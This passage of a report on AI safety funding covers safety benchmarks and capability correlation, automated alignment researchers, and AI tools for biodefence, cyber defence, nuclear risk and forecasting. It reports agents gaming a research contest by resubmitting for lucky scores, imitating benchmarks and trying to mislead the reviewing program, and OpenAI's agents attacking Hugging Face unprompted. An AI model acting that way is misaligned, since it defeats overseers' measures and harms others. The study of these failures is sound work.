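| MT-Bench | Giving answers in conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
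| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Their results for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, show that the choice of measure could matter as much as the choice of subject. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

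Suppose a weak model always states 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model always states 80 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its calibration is worse, but its score is

(0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.10,

which looks much better. The first term measures the error in calibration, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between the Brier score and accuracy in language models, but only 20.1 per cent for a measure that used the calibration error alone.

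These figures describe models of early 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and may not hold for current systems. By then, some benchmarks no longer measured what they once had. Researchers designed ANLI, for example, to expose weaknesses in earlier language models, but by 2024 it had an 81.5 per cent correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that new safety benchmarks be published with their correlation with capability, and that developers recheck the benchmarks as training methods change.

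The sample was also small. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 70 per cent, and the range would be wider after accounting for many of the models coming from the same few developers. Companies able to train the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into chat assistants, are partial evidence against this explanation. The correlation was still 69.7 per cent for TruthfulQA and 64.2 per cent for MT-Bench.

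A high correlation with general capabilities suggests that developers will probably improve a property anyway, so extra safety money should go elsewhere, even if the property is important. By the same reasoning, the most promising subjects are those with low or negative correlations, such as sycophancy and knowledge useful for weapons. But Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation can also come from a benchmark that measures nothing of interest.

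### Risk statements in papers

The correlation test applies to benchmarks, but funders usually have to judge projects. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) suggest that researchers attach a statement to each safety paper about its effect on existential risk. Their form has fifteen questions: eight about the long-term effect on advanced AI, six about the balance between safety and capability, and one that leaves room for doubts.

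They filled in the form for several papers, including *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, which they wrote with other researchers. That paper introduced 25 text adventure games in which every action is labeled for its morality, and an "artificial conscience" that steers AI players away from immoral actions.

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer the form's question about long-term effects by saying that the work could help developers give AI systems goals closer to human values. Indirectly, it could support safety standards and make progress easier to measure. The form also calls for a scenario in which the research prevents a sudden, large loss of life. They imagine AI systems that control critical equipment and cause mass harm because they are ignorant of basic human values. They concede that the games offer few opportunities to seek power and that people could remove an artificial conscience.

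Other questions are whether the results are fragile, whether AI could ever do much better than people at the task, whether the method relies on people being reliable, and whether it sacrifices usefulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that people labelled all the moral choices and so can already avoid the harmful ones, which leaves little room for AI to outperform them. They add that the method uses human labels during development but does not need reliable people once it is running.

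On the balance between safety and capability, the researchers answer that the games give developers little new material for building stronger game-playing systems because they largely overlap with an existing collection. The next question on the form is how the work might speed up AI or bring danger closer. The researchers had modified a widely used software library to generate text faster so that they could finish their experiments in a reasonable time, which also helps capability research. They consider this effect minor because other tools already offered similar speed. The remaining questions are whether the work advances ordinary AI tasks or general skills such as planning, whether the skill is correlated with general ability in people, and whether safety improves only because capability does.

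The statement makes the argument's weak point easier to find. A critic could say that an AI system able to run critical equipment is unlikely to be ignorant of basic morality, and Ren and colleagues' result for ETHICS supports this, since more capable models recognised moral norms better. But a system can recognise norms without acting on them, and the games measure behaviour. The answers contain no estimate of how much the work reduces the risk. Researchers who fill in a form about their own paper also have an interest in the outcome, so a funder would want someone else to answer the questions too.

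Another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples, adversarial training, does well on one part of the form and badly on another. It teaches an image classifier to withstand deliberately altered pictures, but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. These drawbacks make it clear that the method is not disguised capability research, but they are also why, the two report, most image classifiers in real use do without it. A safety method that also improves the product is more likely to reach users, but its effect on the total risk is harder to judge.

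Some researchers argue that they must build more capable systems to study the most serious safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that other people will build those systems anyway, and that safety researchers have plenty of neglected problems to work on in the meantime. This is a good reason for a donor not to fund work on general capabilities, but it is less useful to a company whose safety and product staff train the same model.

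### Training on human feedback

Of the common cases, training on human feedback is the hardest to classify as safety or capability research. People compare several answers from a model, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answers those people prefer. The technique is useful because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than write one. It helped turn language models into assistants that follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, which made them safer to use and easier to sell.

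Harding and Kirk-Giannini count feedback training as safety research, since developers can use it to reduce harm from current systems. Supporters also distinguish what a system can do from how easily people can direct it towards a chosen goal. On this view, feedback training mainly makes systems easier to direct, which will matter more as they become more powerful.

Hendrycks and Mazeika emphasise that users prefer smarter models. Training a model on people's preferences about summaries, answers and code can therefore make it more capable in general, even if developers call those preferences "human values". Companies had long used feedback from users to improve search engines and advertising without calling it safety work. Ren and colleagues' results fit the claim that users prefer smarter models. Scores on MT-Bench had a 78.7 per cent correlation with capability, and scores on Chatbot Arena,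 where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, had a 62.1 per cent correlation.

These correlations show that people tend to prefer more capable models, but not how feedback training changes a particular model. Measuring that would require comparing the same model before and after training, on both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues report one roughly similar comparison, in which calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in base models. Training a model to be pleasant to talk to may therefore make its confidence less trustworthy, although chat models differ from base models in more than human feedback.

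The commercial effect complicates the judgement further. Suppose feedback training halves the rate of harmful answers from 10 to 5 per 1,000 requests, but the better product attracts three times as many requests. A service that received a million requests before the change would go from 10,000 harmful answers to 15,000. Higher sales could also pay for the next, more capable model. But if customers would otherwise have gone to a competitor that didn't use such training, total harm might well have fallen.

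Both readings can be right, depending on what a project's feedback concerns. Companies have good reason to pay for feedback that makes answers clearer and more helpful, so a donor would add little even if the work counted as safety research. Feedback on how a model should respond to rare and very dangerous requests attracts fewer customers and is more likely to need outside money. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest training models on lasting human goods, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of on preferences about tasks.

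### Automated safety researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do safety research themselves. It covers ten alignment failures, which are ways a model departs from what people want of it.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer to agree with the user |
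| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or secret steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, something that contradicts the model's own knowledge |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
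| Social bias | Writing differently about people because of their social group |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, a team of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate evaluator scored the model, and every agent could see the scores and build on the others' methods. The rules banned training on the benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

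The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, is half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. In each case the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then picked one method per failure for further tests, and these methods nearly always did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

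For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method outperformed the human methods on all seven, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85 per cent of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

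Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, but the people submitted an idea once and could not improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Researchers at the leading companies might have produced better ideas with more time and resources. The experiment therefore shows that agents can search many methods quickly, but not that they have better judgement than experienced people. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction.

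Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each agent and $150 an hour for each person. At those rates, running five agents for 6.4 hours costs about $130, excluding hardware, while employing one person for eight hours costs $1,200. If ideas for fixing known failures have become this cheap, additional money may do more good if spent on trustworthy tests than on more ideas.

Chen and colleagues also checked capability, rejecting any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check detects only losses, so a method that made a model both safer and more capable would pass. Ren and colleagues instead ask whether greater capability alone would have produced the gain in safety. Their 2024 results suggest that it would not have done so for sycophancy or jailbreaks, but the two studies used different models and mostly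 different tests.

Earlier work in 2026 had supported the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Anthropic says its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. That result is harder to classify, because a better way to train strong models could also help capability research.

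Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic task. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its data, and the early version had already received some safety training.

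Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but some imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result, though an agent that tried harder to cheat might be more difficult to catch.

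Nobody yet knows how much these methods would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the agents can work only on failures that someone already knows how to measure. The study's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately.

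Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Capability researchers can often get quicker feedback. Automating both could then speed up capability research more than safety research, the opposite of what advocates of differential technology development want.

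## Using AI against pandemics, cyberattacks, war and poor decisions

Funding for AI research can also go to tools against particular hazards, some unrelated to AI. Such a tool lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it does its task well, people use it, and it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. It must also help defenders more than attackers, since many of these tools are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. Most tests measure only how well a tool does its task, such as how many software flaws it finds or elections it predicts, and researchers can't count the pandemics it prevents.

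### Pandemics

One way to prevent an engineered pandemic is to stop people from obtaining the genetic material for it. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and refuse any that match. AI could improve this screening by recognising dangerous sequences that don't closely resemble the ones used for comparison. Forethought hopes that better screening will keep malicious people from making new pandemic viruses.

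Dangerous orders are expensive to find because they are rare. Suppose a company receives a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and its software flags 99 per cent of the dangerous orders and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would examine about 1,010 orders to find the ten. If AI removed 90 per cent of the false alarms, they would examine only about 110. More companies might screen their orders if it cost less.

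But software can't screen orders sent to companies that don't use it. If the companies that screen handle 60 per cent of all orders, and dangerous orders are spread evenly, a tool that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous orders it checks will stop 57 per cent of all dangerous orders. It will stop fewer if people with bad intentions avoid those companies. A law requiring every company to screen could therefore stop more dangerous orders than a better model would. Companies would also have to protect a good screening model from theft, because it would contain knowledge about which sequences are dangerous.

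AI could also help people notice an outbreak sooner. Health agencies can sequence the genetic material in sewage or patients' samples, and software can look for unfamiliar sequences that become more common from week to week. An ordinary laboratory test looks for one known virus and would miss a new one. If infections double every four days, an alert 12 days earlier would come when there are one-eighth as many infections, say 1,000 instead of 8,000, and health workers may still be able to trace them all. However, unfamiliar sequences are often harmless, and if officials spend 12 days confirming the alert before they act, they lose the whole advantage.

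In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation, a charity linked to the AI company, prioritises defences that work against any pathogen. His examples include protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which would help even if nobody identified the pathogen in time.

In vaccine development, AI mainly speeds up design. The "100 Days Mission" of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) aims to produce vaccines against epidemic diseases within 100 days. Suppose design took 10 of those days, and trials, manufacturing and approval took the other 90. AI that finished the design in one day would only reduce the total to 91 days. To save much more time, AI would have to predict safety and effectiveness well enough for regulators to accept smaller trials.

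OpenAI's main programme in this area is Rosalind Biodefense, which it launched in May 2026. It uses GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the programme pays for vetted developers to use the model in tools for detecting outbreaks, screening, modelling epidemics and similar work. It also gives selected agencies of the United States and its allies access to the model.

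The partners' plans are at different stages. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether AI can help it choose and test possible treatments and vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to add GPT-Rosalind to a system for screening altered enzymes. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA use the model for DNA screening. CEPI's use is the most urgent. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that CEPI is applying the model to an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola, which has no licensed vaccine, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

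OpenAI's announcement contains no measured results. The company's action plan of June 2026, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, says that its partnerships "will help generate evidence" about how AI can strengthen defences, so this evidence was still to come. Buntz considers an experiment with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to be OpenAI's most concrete laboratory result. In it, an automated laboratory directed by GPT-5 cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40 per cent. Cheaper proteins might help vaccine researchers, but the experiment wasn't about biodefence. Buntz also points out that the saving came from the whole system, including robots and the people who prepared the samples, not from the model alone.

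OpenAI restricts access because a model that helps with vaccines may also help someone make a pathogen. In July 2025 it began treating its model ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added safeguards. Vetting users can give defenders an advantage, but only until an equally capable model is available to everyone.

Public health agencies also need staff and hospitals to act on AI warnings. Buntz notes that President Trump's budget request for 2027 would cut $356 million from the federal office for health emergencies and end a programme that prepares hospitals for disasters, although it would spare medical countermeasures and the national stockpile. An early-warning system would be less useful if fewer hospitals were ready to respond.

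### Cyberattacks

AI can help defenders find and repair software flaws before attackers use them to break into computers. Cyberattacks could contribute indirectly to a global catastrophe by shutting down power or water systems, or by giving criminals a powerful AI model. Forethought argues that strong security would limit the spread of such models, which could make it easier for developers to agree not to race. Strong security might also keep a rogue AI system from copying itself out of its developer's computers.

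The US defence research agency DARPA tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in this software. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code and scored points for working patches, speed and accurate reports.

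DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semi-final a year earlier, they found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind.

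DARPA put the average cost at about $152 a task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every success as a task, including a correct report about a flaw that someone else had found. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, partly because seven teams were often working on the same flaw. That may still be cheaper than hiring experts. The same presentation shows that all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs, and that the systems found six real flaws in C programs but patched none of them.

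After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The companies that run power plants, hospitals and similar services were slower to take part. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies didn't understand how the system would work with their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission.

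In 2026 AI companies began to give defenders early access to models they considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations later joined.

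Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which often depend on volunteers. By May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security companies, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them.

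People fixed these flaws much more slowly than the model found them. The table compares the Cloud Security Alliance's May figures for open-source flaws of every severity with those on a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects involved | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
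| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Projects patched 532 flaws in these 164 days, a little over three a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The backlog may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because Anthropic can miss repairs that nobody announces, and 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. The security company VulnCheck also found several patches that appeared before Anthropic had reported the flaw, so Anthropic's reports didn't prompt every repair.

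Organisations that repaired their own code did better. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and that business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a less powerful model. Volunteers must confirm each report and find time to write a repair, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A paid programmer might help them far more than reports of another thousand flaws.

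In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic withholds details so that attackers can't use them. Its dashboard partly addresses the complaint about trust by listing a code derived from each finding, so that when Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can check that it hasn't altered them. Once Anthropic has reported a flaw, the dashboard also shows how serious its reviewers think the flaw is, but outsiders can't check that rating until the disclosure period ends, because the project and the type of flaw are hidden until then.

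OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders in August, along with a specialised model. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source projects. Another part of Daybreak, Patch the Planet, better fits the need shown by the open-source figures, because it helps projects turn reports into repairs. More than 30 projects, including the programming language Python, had joined when ITPro published *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

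Attackers can use the same abilities. Anthropic warned in May that other companies would soon have equally capable models and that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which showed that an AI system can also misuse these skills without anyone telling it to. Early access helps defenders only if they install fixes before attackers get a similar model. Hospitals and factories may not manage this because they often run specialised equipment that is hard to update.

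### Nuclear war

AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war by helping countries check that others obey arms-control treaties. Forethought observes that governments sometimes turn down agreements they would all prefer, because none can trust the others to comply. AI might interpret satellite images and sensor readings more reliably. It might also act as an inspector that reveals only whether a site complies, so a country could admit it to sites it would never open to foreign officials.

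Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation, *G* what a country gains by cheating undetected, and *L* what it loses if others catch it. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, or *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a country would gain three times as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from being caught, inspectors must catch more than 75 per cent of violations to deter it. AI that raised the detection rate from 60 to 80 per cent could then make an ineffective treaty work. But if the loss is three times the gain, any rate above 25 per cent is enough, so the treaty would have worked without AI. Countries could get the same result by agreeing on harsher penalties. If they aren't willing to punish violations, no level of detection will deter them.

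Both sides would also have to trust the software. The inspected country might fear that the software was leaking secrets, and the inspecting countries might fear that their rival had tampered with it. Software that can count mobile missile launchers in satellite images can also help an enemy find them, and a country that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early.

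A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a government that detects an attack has only minutes to decide what to do. AI could combine data from many sensors to give the alarm sooner and rule out more false alarms. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false.

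However, people might question a system's warnings less if it were more reliable. Suppose a system gives a false alarm once every 25 years, and leaders respond to a false alarm by launching missiles 1 per cent of the time. The yearly risk of an accidental war is 0.04 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,500. Now suppose AI reduces false alarms to one every 250 years, but leaders trust the improved system so much that they would launch after 20 per cent of its false alarms. The yearly risk is then 0.004 × 0.2, or 1 in 1,250, which is twice as high as before even though false alarms are ten times rarer.

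Faster warning has the same ambiguity. A government can use five extra minutes to check the alarm with people and other sensors, or to launch its own missiles before the enemy's arrive. If its rival expects it to launch, a technical fault on either side becomes more dangerous. Software meant to detect preparations for an attack adds another danger, because the country that receives the warning may strike first against an enemy that was only carrying out an exercise. Governments can avoid much of this without AI, by deciding in advance that no launch may depend on a single warning system and by keeping direct lines of communication with their rivals.

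### Forecasting

Good forecasts could help governments prepare for dangers before they become obvious. Forethought is particularly interested in forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects. It also suggests that rival countries might agree more easily if they trusted the same AI forecaster.

AI systems have improved very quickly at forecasting, but by the middle of 2025 their contests with professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus showed no sign that the gap was closing. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores of −11.3 and −8.9 for the last two quarters of 2024, and −17.7 and −20.0 for the first two quarters of 2025, where a negative score means that the AI systems did worse. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) still put its professionals ahead and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027.

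Progress since then seems to have been faster. In the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest, hundreds of people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of events such as changes in the oil price. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the contest that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent under 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four companies that had raised over $15 million between them.

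The result is limited because the entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The scoring also most rewards forecasts that are close to the truth for the longest time, which favours entrants who update constantly. AI has a real advantage here because it can read the news all night, unlike a person who forecasts as a hobby, but that doesn't show better judgement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

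ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI's forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to Epoch AI, some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI models had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

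There are two good objections to this claim. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out that the superforecasters answered their questions only once, in 2024. The institute therefore has to use statistics to compare those answers with AI forecasts on later questions, and the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but it describes the weakness correctly.

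*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises the other objection. On market questions, ForecastBench gives the AI system the current market price, which is already a good forecast, so a system could do well without any skill by repeating it. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Dominus found that none had clearly beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the few that would do so by luck among so many. The superforecasters' median answer didn't clearly beat it either. Parity on these questions may therefore mean only that people and machines are about equally good at using a market price. Many catastrophic risks have no well-informed market whose price a forecaster could copy.

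Rare disasters are also hard to use as a test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. If the higher figure is right, there is still a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

that none of them happens. If the lower figure is right, the probability is about 90 per cent. A year without disasters would therefore favour the lower forecast by odds of only about five to two, even though the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten. An excellent record on elections and oil prices doesn't settle which forecaster to believe about extinction.

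Human forecasters' record on such subjects gives no reason to think general forecasting skill is enough. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to discuss risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

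Decisions also require conditional forecasts, at which AI is less proven. A health minister deciding whether to stockpile vaccines wants to know how likely a pandemic is with the stockpile and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate answer can mislead. If countries buy vaccines because an outbreak already looks likely, outbreaks will be more common after purchases even though the purchases didn't cause them.

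The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and replay it many times to see what difference the decision makes, which they can't do with history. Success in the game would show that an AI system can tell causes from coincidences in a simple world, though perhaps not in the real one.

Forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from the summer of 2026, when leading forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved maths problems, by the end of the year. They had also underestimated progress in earlier years. Some experts think this is a single run of bad luck, since all the errors concern the same trend, while others think the usual method of starting from past averages works badly for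 AI. If the second group is right, the forecasts that matter most to AI safety may be among the least trustworthy.

### Whether forecasts change decisions

A forecast is useful only if somebody might act differently because of it. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a programme that would prevent $50 billion of damage from a pandemic. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of the pandemic is above 2 per cent. A more accurate forecast that lowers the estimate from 6 to 3 per cent would not change the decision, but one that lowers it from 3 to 1 per cent should lead the government to reject the programme.

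In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of Mantic, a British forecasting company, says customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic has also worked for the British government, but the article doesn't describe a policy that changed as a result. Traders have an obvious reason to adopt a better forecast because they can make money from it within days, whereas a minister who prepares for a disaster that never comes may look wasteful.

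Price used to be another obstacle. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. This lets an official ask hundreds of questions instead of one. But according to Astral Codex Ten, it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously. AI safety organisations may be easier to convince, so their grant decisions could be a good place to test whether forecasts help.

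### Deliberation and negotiation

People may agree about the facts and still disagree about what to do. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested a language model as a mediator. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a social or political question. The model drafted statements it expected the group to support, then revised them after members criticised them. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The experiment involved more than 5,000 people, which makes it strong evidence about ordinary citizens. But they had little to lose by agreeing, whereas a government that signs an arms treaty gives up weapons, however well the mediator's statement is written.

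Negotiation tools could help where agreement is possible but hard to find. Forethought expects them to be most useful when time is short, many parties are involved, or the parties can't safely reveal what they want. For example, a country might accept a cap of up to 80 missiles on each side, while its rival insists on a cap of at least 60. Any cap from 60 to 80 would do, but neither country wants to reveal its limit, because the other would then press for exactly that number. An AI system that knew both limits could propose 70 without revealing them. But the two countries would first have to believe that the system was neutral, and each would have a reason to lie to it about its limit.

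Forethought's worry that coordination tools could help a small group take power applies here too, though it isn't obvious that small groups would benefit most. Five conspirators have only 10 pairs of people who must agree, whereas 500 citizens have 124,750, so easier negotiation removes a larger obstacle for the citizens. But the conspirators may get the tools first, especially if they run an AI company or a government. They could also use compliant AI systems to replace officials who might refuse to cooperate. Giving many people early access would therefore make these tools safer, though AI companies follow the opposite policy for biology and cybersecurity.

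### Comparing the evidence

In order of the evidence that they can reduce danger outside a test, these uses rank as follows.

| Use | Strongest evidence | What would show a lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repairing software | Hundreds of patches in widely used programs | Fewer successful attacks on users who install the patches |
| 2. Forecasting | First and second places in the 2026 Metaculus Cup | Better decisions by officials who receive AI forecasts |
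| 3. Deliberation | A large experiment with ordinary citizens | Lasting agreements between parties with much to lose |
| 4. Biodefence with GPT-Rosalind | A related saving in the cost of making proteins | Earlier detection of an outbreak, or earlier vaccines |
| 5. Treaty verification, nuclear warning and negotiation | Arguments about incentives | Successful trials that rival governments both accept |

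Software repair ranks above forecasting because each correct patch removes a real weakness. On task performance alone, forecasting would rank first, since AI now competes with very good human forecasters, whereas the systems in DARPA's final failed to patch a third of the planted flaws. Patching software does not necessarily lower the risk of global catastrophe, because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw. Removing 629 flaws could make a large difference to one system and almost none to another.

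A simulated outbreak could justify giving biodefence higher priority without waiting for a real pandemic. OpenAI's partners could run the simulation with several teams, give GPT-Rosalind to half of them at random, and measure how long each team takes to identify the pathogen and choose a vaccine candidate. If the teams with the model were several weeks faster, that would be much better evidence that it helps than a list of partners. If they were faster only at reading the literature, CEPI would know to spend additional money on trials or manufacturing instead.

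## Applications meant to serve the distant future

Pandemic sensors and software patches would be useful within years if they worked, but some people also want AI to serve goals whose benefits lie centuries away, such as settling space or preserving knowledge for distant generations. An application belongs in this class if its effect would last a century or more and would not come about anyway if people delayed the work.

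Without the condition about waiting, it is easy to greatly overestimate what a project contributes. Suppose a benefit will end on a fixed date a million years from now, and research today makes it begin ten years sooner. The research adds only ten of the roughly million years of benefit.

### Nuclear waste, archives and institutions

Nuclear waste has lasting effects. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 97 per cent of it remains after a thousand years. AI could help engineers model how water moves through the rock around a burial site. But well-maintained surface stores can hold the waste for decades, and it becomes easier to bury as it cools. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which produce much of the early heat, have half-lives of about 30 years, so only a tenth of them is left after a century. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, suggests that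 ships able to bring metals back from asteroids might also carry nuclear waste away from the Earth, though an accident at launch could scatter it. The best reason to bury waste soon is that a future society might stop looking after the stores, but burial requires a site and a budget more than new AI.

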